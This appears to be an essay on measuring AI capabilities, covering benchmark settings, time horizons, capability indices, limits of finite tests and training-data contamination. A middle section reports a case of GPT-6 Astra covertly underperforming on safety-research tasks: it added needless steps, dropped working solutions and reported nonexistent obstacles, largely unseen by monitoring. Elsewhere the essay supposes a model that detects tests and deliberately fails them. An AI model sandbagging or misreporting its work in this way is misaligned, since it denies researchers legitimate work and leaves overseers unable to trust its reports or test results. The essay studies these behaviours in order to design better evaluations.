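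The computer an agent works on can also affect the result. Anthropic describes a statistics task in which some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but a smaller machine runs out before the model has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can carry on. A school or company that will run an agent on modest machines should test it on similar ones.

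Hosted open-weight models are a cheap way to avoid the problems of closed ones, but evaluators have to trust the company that runs the model, and Epoch AI's results suggest that this is a bigger drawback than the previous section implied. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs and holding everything else constant, and the scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others allowed less text than they advertised. One never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, so the differences are larger than a careful evaluator would report. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 points on another benchmark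 between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which makes it harder to test a model reliably in the week of its release.

Settings can differ within a single published comparison. When GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had worked on them. If Fable had averaged 50% on the 113, its score over all 122 could have been between 46% and 54%, depending on the missing nine. In that case, the missing tasks could have closed much of the 5.5-point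 gap, but not all of it.

### Time horizons

A score on one benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right, so tracking progress over years requires some way of combining tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this by measuring the length of tasks. It pays people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

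$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes people, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.7$, the model would solve half of the 12-hour tasks, a third of the 24-hour tasks and 80% of the three-hour ones. The horizon refers to human working time, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work by itself for 12 hours.

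*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The last estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or nearly four doublings, which is about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee explains that to place the middle of the curve, METR needs tasks that the model solves and longer ones that it doesn't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The data therefore showed that it was better than earlier models, but not by how much.

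METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, whose lengths METR partly estimates, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The longer tasks help with the statistical problem, but estimating their lengths introduces a new problem because nobody has timed a person doing the work.

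A horizon leaves out much of what makes real work hard. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from such work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require economical use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many workers. These objections are strong reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the length of a job that one could hand over to a model. They are weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because a flaw common to every model's test need not distort the growth from one model to the next.

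### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a curve of the same kind, borrowed from the statistics of school examinations. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best match all the published scores. This method can compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 166 would score 40% and a model at 174 would score 60%. If the difficulty were 120 instead, both would score above 98%, which is why old benchmarks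 do little to separate new models.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 in October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 the next month, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

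The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so a model at 174 is not twice as capable as one at 87. The index also reduces each model to a single number, so two models can tie even if one is better at mathematics and the other at writing. It covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and developers who train for those benchmarks can raise the number without a matching gain elsewhere. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This evidence is anecdotal, but a model could have these weaknesses and still tie with another on the index.

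People already base important conclusions on such scales. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index when it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio relies on the logistic formula's assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The interval does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

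### Scores and real work

METR (2026) tested whether code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the code. It asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, alongside the original human ones. Many of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept. The hidden tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also have to maintain it afterwards. The review covered 95 of the 500 problems, and the share of rejections may be different for newer models.

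In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks, and Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate its work. A report with two-thirds of its elements right may still need a person to redo it, so a mark of 65% does not mean that 65% of the jobs were finished. In an earlier attempt in February, models failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher gave them, but he used different tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

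OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses figures from inside the company to estimate that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

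Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons and forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The horizon on OpenAI's own work does look much lower. If we take the middle of each band as the length of its tasks (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two October figures, it crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's central estimate for a model released eight months earlier was 12 hours. The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon on OpenAI's work doubled roughly every five months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's chart.

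This calculation depends on two points per month, on estimated task lengths, and on whatever mix of tasks OpenAI's researchers gave their agents. Naam's claim about a growing gap concerns 80% success, where OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. Both findings can be right if agents are improving faster at succeeding sometimes than at succeeding reliably. The 80% figure matters more to a user who can't check every result.

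Models seem weakest where nobody can check an answer automatically. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests that models are weaker in such areas because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers for the same reason. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate models' ability most on work that is hard to check, though these tasks are too few to show by how much.

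### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model solves a problem under stated conditions, that shows it can solve the problem under those conditions, once the evaluator has ruled out a few other explanations, such as a lucky guess, a leaked answer or faulty scoring. A lucky guess is plausible on a multiple-choice question with four options but unlikely on a long proof. A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the capability or may not have tried hard, the harness may have lacked a tool, the budget may have run out, or the provider may have cut off the answer.

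Repeating a test helps only with some causes of failure. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and that a capable model would show it in half of all attempts. One failure lowers the probability to 33%, and three independent failures lower it to 11%. But if the model failed because it lacked a tool, it will keep failing for that reason, and repeating the test will give no more evidence about the capability. An evaluator who wants to report that a model can't do something has to vary the prompts, tools and budget, and describe what they tried.

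In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on AI safety research, an unusually clear case of low effort. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks, described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). The two tasks in a pair had the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16%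 when it looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

An evaluator who had seen only the safety version would have put Astra's success rate at 10%. But Astra could do better, since it succeeded 16% of the time when the same technical work was framed differently. Even 16% may not be its limit, because a third framing or a better harness might raise the rate further.

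Open refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra refused, 5 of the 6 points remained, and removing runs in which Astra wrote in its reasoning that it intended to hold back left 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. This links the doubts to the poor work but does not prove they caused it, since the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence in the model's reasoning that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its release, though it could not exclude motives that did not appear there.

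OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less in most of the sessions that first raised concern. Reading transcripts, the usual way to check a suspicious failure, would therefore not have been enough. The matched tasks revealed the behaviour from inputs and outputs alone because they changed the framing but kept the work the same. An evaluator can use the same design wherever a low score would be reassuring, for instance by giving the model a dangerous task and a harmless one that require the same skills. If the model does much better on the harmless task, its low score on the dangerous one is poor evidence that it lacks those skills.

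## What a finite set of tests can prove

A success shows that a model can solve one particular problem. Most capability claims also cover problems that nobody has tried, and success on the tested problems doesn't logically guarantee success on those. Suppose each test item is a string of ten binary digits with a yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 such strings. If a model answers 1,000 of them correctly, its results fit all $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) possible ways of answering the other 24 equally well, and only one of those ways is entirely correct.

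David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates it by asking what grounds we have for expecting the 501st raven to be black when the 500 we have seen were all black.

### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything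 typed so far and types the next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the programmers need not have done any of that thinking. If someone had a working computer model of a human mind, other software could convert it into a table automatically, and the table might then deserve as much credit for intelligence as the original. Evaluators can leave this dispute open, because both sides agree on what the machine would answer. Block's machine can converse for an hour, whatever we think of its intelligence. The example is a problem for claims about how a system produces its answers, because no further question within the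 hour would reveal that the machine uses a table, as four-digit numbers did for the table of sums.

Even a much smaller table can cast doubt on claims about capability. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, asks it 200 questions and gets 200 expert answers. A table containing only those 200 answers would have produced the same results, but it couldn't help anyone with a question outside the test.

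An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. A model might detect that the 200 questions are a test and route them to a weak component that gets them wrong, while answering everyone else's questions in full. The evaluator would then wrongly report that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Neither case realistically describes current models. But dismissing them requires a belief about how models work that does not come from the 200 results. Test results extend to new inputs only with an added assumption, either about the model or about how the new inputs relate to the tested ones. Two people who make different assumptions can reasonably disagree about what the model will do next, even when they have the same results.

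### The reply from size

Block considers the objection that his table could never exist. He starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only $10^{15}$ of them make sense (a figure he calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair defence of his argument, but an evaluator tests a model that runs on a real computer and can take physical limits into account.

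In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the objection using the example of addition. A book that gave the sum of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers would need $10^{200}$ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$. Anyone could get every sum right by following a pamphlet that contained a small table for adding single digits and instructions for carrying. A book that covered only $10^{20}$ of the possible lists would not help someone cheat, because the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in $10^{180}$.

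Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover every possibility. Each extra bit of information doubles the number of possible conversations, so a store of $N$ bits can cover all conversations only up to about $\log_2 N$ bits long. Shieber assumes the universe can store $10^{200}$ bits, a generous estimate, which gives a limit of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the limit is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store $10^{1000}$ times as much as he assumes, the limit would be only about 800 words.

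The same arithmetic applies to a language model. One with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 trillion bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 41. It therefore cannot store a separate answer for every possible question longer than about 41 letters, or eight words.

The size limit matters only if the evaluator samples the questions at random. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Likewise, if a system handles 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that it can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is below 1 in 500. No table could hold half of them, so the system must be using regularities in the answers, as the pamphlet does with sums.

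This argument does not rule out contamination, because the answers to a published benchmark of 500 questions fit easily on any computer. Shieber stresses that the judge has to choose questions at random and keep them secret, and warns about the "cooked demo", in which a questioner stays on topics that the machine can handle. Real questions are also much less varied than all possible strings of words. If 60% of the school's homework came from a few popular textbooks, a model could score 60% by storing the answers to those books.

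Ruling out a complete table doesn't show what the model does instead. Block suggests a hybrid of a fairly small table and tricks like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He thinks this hybrid might do as well as most people in a Turing test. Levesque also asks whether some more devious method might fit in a small book. He argues that no such method would work for addition without real adding, but this is much harder to show for a whole language.

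Aaronson describes a stronger version of the reply, which other critics have used against the philosopher John Searle. They argue that a compact program that passed the test would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it passed with so little storage. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. Evaluators would be safer concluding only that a compact system that passes a large, random and secret test is using some structure in the task on most inputs.

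### Averages over many environments

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove theorems about which claims a finite test can support. They define a task as a source of items together with a judge that scores the model's responses. A task family is the set of tasks that a claim covers. A capability is any summary of the model's performance that depends only on how its scores are distributed on those tasks, such as its average error on each task or on the worst one. This definition doesn't depend on how the model works, so Block's machine would again count as capable.

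The evaluator can test the model on a finite number of items and choose each item based on earlier results. The test is good enough if, for every possible model, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

Suppose the maker of a maths tutor wants to estimate its error rate to within $\varepsilon$ at each of $m$ schools, which set different mixes of problems. Wu and colleagues call such sources of problems environments. If the schools' problems have nothing in common, test results from one school don't help estimate the error rate at another. Each school needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, just as it takes about that many tosses to estimate a coin's bias to within $\varepsilon$, so the total is on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 schools and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is about 40,000 tests, ignoring a constant factor.

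Far fewer tests are enough when the schools' problems overlap. The evaluator can draw all the tests from one shared pool and reuse every result for every school. Let $p_i(z)$ be the probability of problem $z$ at school $i$, and $q(z)$ its probability in the pool. To estimate the error rate at school $i$, the evaluator multiplies each result by $p_i(z)/q(z)$, so that problems common at that school count for more. The method works badly if some of these weights are very large, because a few results then dominate the estimate. The χ²-radius measures how far this problem remains when the evaluator chooses the best possible pool:

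$$V = \min_q \max_i \sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of $(1+V)\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tests are enough. If all the schools set the same mix, $V$ is 0. If no school sets any problem more than twice as often as it appears in the pool, $V$ is at most 1. Testing 100 such schools separately would take on the order of $100\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tests, so sharing tests reduces the number needed by a factor of about 50. If the 100 schools have no problems in common, $V$ is 99 and sharing doesn't reduce the number.

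They also show that sampling from a pool cannot, in general, work with fewer than about $V/\varepsilon^2$ tests, as long as no school relies heavily on problems the pool almost never contains. Whether the limit holds without this condition is an open question.

The positive result holds for any model, even a lookup table, because it depends only on random sampling. The added assumption is that the evaluator knows what mix of problems each school sets. If a new school sets problems that are missing from the pool, the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

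### Rules without exceptions

Averages don't settle claims such as "it always adds correctly" or "it never gives out a password", because a single failure would make them false. Wu and colleagues study such claims by representing the model as a Boolean circuit of limited size, which computes an answer from $n$ binary digits through simple logical steps. An evaluator must estimate how many of the $2^n$ possible inputs the model fails on. If $T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}$, no method of choosing $T$ tests can estimate this number to within $M$ with probability 2/3 on every such circuit.

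The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on $2M+1$ consecutive inputs, starting at a random point. The two give the same results unless a test lands on one of those inputs, and the chance of that is at most $T(2M+1)/2^n$, or 25%. Otherwise, the evaluator sees only passes and has to give the same estimate for both models. Since their true failure counts differ by $2M+1$, the estimate will be wrong by more than $M$ for at least one of them.

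The faulty model needs only one extra check, for whether the input lies between two numbers. If the column-adding program from earlier can add any two numbers below $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs. A programmer could add one line that makes it give wrong answers for a million consecutive pairs. An evaluator could then run 4.6 trillion tests and still have about a 75% chance of seeing no failures.

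This weakens the reply based on size. A compact program can't contain a table of every answer, but it can easily contain a good general method and a short list of exceptions. A switch that detects tests can be just as short if the tests share a feature, such as a standard layout. Shieber's argument still holds because he counts a system as having a general capacity if it handles a large enough share of inputs, and the faulty adder fails on only about one pair in 18 trillion. But a compact model that passes a random test may still break the rule on some inputs.

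The theorem shows that, in the worst case, some small circuits would fool the evaluator, but it does not establish whether training tends to produce models like them. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the kind used in language models, but their proof covers only circuits. For many purposes, one failure in 18 trillion would not matter, but it would if an attacker could find the bad inputs or if people often used them.

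Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a binary string is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator already knows that the model computes some parity function, a model that computes the wrong one has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. If the model could be any circuit, passing those 20 tests would prove very little.

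### Three hundred passes

Often an evaluator sees no failures and wants to say that failures are rare. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent random tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes the method, in the sense that if the true rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. Even a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 wrong answers in a million problems. In general, it takes about $3/p$ passes to bound the rate at $p$, so a bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 passes and one in a million takes about 3 million, and no finite number of passes can bring the bound to zero.

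If the evaluator tests several models and reports whichever one has a perfect score, 300 tests are no longer enough, because it is more likely that at least one bad model passes by luck. A theorem by Leslie Valiant that Aaronson explains gives the number of tests each model needs as $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$ for $k$ models, where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate to rule out and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. For a 1% failure rate and a 5% risk, this is about 300 tests for one model and about 600 each for 20 models.

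These figures hold only for future inputs that come from the same source as the tests, as in the classical held-out test. Suppose 5% of the problems that pupils bring are of a kind missing from the test, such as problems with diagrams, and the model fails on all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be almost 6%, even though the bound of 1% was correct for the kinds of problems the test covered.

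Aaronson considers this reliance on a single source the theory's most serious drawback. He writes that the theory describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any observed before. He regards finding a mathematical theory of the second kind of learning as an important open problem.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

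Some assumptions are fairly easy to check. The school can log its pupils' questions, compare them with the test and draw the next test from the log. This supports the assumption that future questions will resemble the tested ones, at least until the curriculum changes. Drawing tests from real use also makes it harder for a model to tell a test from real use. Matched tasks like OpenAI's can help check whether a model treats the two differently.

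Any claim about how a model will behave on a new kind of input requires an assumption about what the model has learned. People often assume it has learned the simpler program, such as one that always adds rather than one that adds except on a million strange pairs. This is reasonable, but the two programs differ by only one line, so a mild preference for simplicity would only slightly favour the one that always adds.

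The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that how simple a hypothesis seems can also depend on the language used to state it. In Aaronson's version of his example, "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, and in a language with a word for grue but none for green, that hypothesis would be simpler to state than the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Aaronson thinks such words fit the structure of the world poorly, but he accepts that explaining why is a real philosophical problem.

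More tests on new kinds of input can help, but predicting from them also requires an assumption. If a model trained on textbook problems also does well on exam problems, this is evidence that it will do well on engineering problems only if the change from exam to engineering problems resembles the change from textbook to exam problems.

Evidence from outside the test can reduce this dependence. An evaluator who found wrong sums for a certain range of numbers in a model's training data would know where to look for exceptions. Experimenters can also train many models on data they control and see how often isolated failures appear. Examining a model's internals may sometimes show whether it uses the same method on tested and untested inputs.

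## Searching the training data for test material

When a developer has published a model's training data, an evaluator can search it for the test items. This is the most direct way to find out what was new to the model, but a text search alone is not enough. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere. The training data might contain that exact request, a rewording of it, or a function called VolSphere in another programming language. The VolSphere function shares hardly any text with the test item, but a model that has learned from it can write the solution.

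The VolSphere function is a real example from the data of Olmo 3, the open-data model family described earlier. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for an item like this, which is worded differently from a test item but teaches its solution. They call training on such items "soft contamination".

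### From matching words to matching problems

The search that takes the least compute is exact matching, in which a program looks for the test item's exact text in the training data. It misses any copy with even one word changed. Matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, can find some altered copies. A 40-word problem contains 28 overlapping runs of 13 words, and a filter can flag any training text that shares one of them. But if a website had changed every tenth word of the problem, no run of 13 would match, and the filter would miss it. It would miss translations for the same reason.

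Embedding search looks for similar content. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of a test item and a training item, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A program ranks the training items by this number and keeps the highest. The ranking depends heavily on topic, so two puzzles about cakes may come out close even if they need different methods, while the same puzzle told about bank accounts may fall below the cut. In the search of Olmo 3's data, fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates, against 60–85% of those above 0.8.

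A language model can then read each remaining pair and judge whether the training item teaches the solution. It can recognise the same problem when the story around it is different, but it only checks the pairs that the embedding search kept, and it makes mistakes. People therefore label a sample of the pairs and compare their labels with the judge's. This estimates the judge's error rate but doesn't correct its errors on the other pairs, and people may disagree about what counts as teaching a solution.

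When a training set is small, an evaluator can compare every training example with every test item. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs, using exact, near-duplicate and semantic matching. A check like this covers only the tasks that developers add at one stage of training, so it can't detect test material that the model learned earlier.

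### Duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant) and a 1% sample of the much larger pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of programming-competition problems, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the pairs and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those it flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems.

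They also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same task. Where the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, and because they did not search most of the pre-training data.

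Even a low rate of wrong acceptances can greatly inflate the share of problems with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of unrelated pairs, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate still has a 63% chance of getting a false one. This has little effect on the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could produce. The 76% for CodeForces is less secure than the 100% for MBPP, although the second judge should have removed many false matches. CodeForces had only 1,150 confirmed pairs, or two to three per problem, and the hand check there used only 23 pairs of each kind. Even if the judge had rejected all 23 unrelated pairs, its rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 12%.

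The figures also depend on a broad definition. The same group had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by type, and for each benchmark, fewer than half were rewordings or translations of the test item.

| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
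| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The opposite question, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

One MBPP problem, for example, asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The method for the second problem also solves the first if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to notice that. A teacher might well describe a pupil who noticed it as generalising. So the 76% means that the main idea of most of the problems could have been in a model's training data, not that three-quarters of CodeForces leaked. This is a strong reason not to treat a correct solution as evidence of a new idea.

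Standard filters catch few of these pairs. The best single filter, which OpenAI described for GPT-4, searches for shared 50-character strings. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably took out the easier cases, so these filters would probably remove a larger share of the duplicates in raw web text.

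Exact copies had survived as well. The Olmo team reported results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, but at least 49.5% of the puzzles were in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), an error the team has since fixed. The model scored 18% after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third, which used the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the last rise. They found no copies in the second stage's data, so they credit the larger, earlier rise to better reasoning. Outsiders could not have separated the two rises in a closed model. The copies were found because Olmo's makers let people inspect its data, so it would be unfair to conclude that the data are unusually contaminated.

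### Whether duplicates raise scores

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it affected any answer. To test for an effect, researchers can estimate the influence of individual training items, which is called data attribution, or train a model from scratch without those items. Spiesberger and colleagues used less compute by further training existing models on duplicates they had made themselves.

Their main test was the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, long stories in which the reader must pick the murderer from two suspects. Each mystery comes with the logical outline used to generate it, so the experimenters could make a semantic duplicate by writing a new story from the same outline. They made duplicates of half the benchmark, added worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, trained Olmo 3 on them and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, which measures the same ability,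 to see whether any gain carried over. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of programming tasks.

| Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same outlines | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
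| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries whose duplicates it had never seen, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. A conventional held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because the unseen half is such a test and the model did well on it.

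However, the flat control is weak evidence. Guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so Olmo 3 was barely above chance before and after. A test that is far too hard for a model can't detect a moderate improvement. A control where the model started at 50 or 60% would have been much more informative, and the researchers recommend choosing one where the model scores well above chance.

The MBPP results do not fit the pattern. Semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points and on HumanEval, the control, by almost 12. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% margins on those differences are about 9 and 10 points, so the gain on HumanEval is better established than the gain on MBPP. Practising small programming tasks may simply have made the model better at them in general. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates gave no clear benefit and one heavily altered version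 lowered the score by almost 9 points, but the copies in Olmo 3's earlier training make those results hard to interpret.

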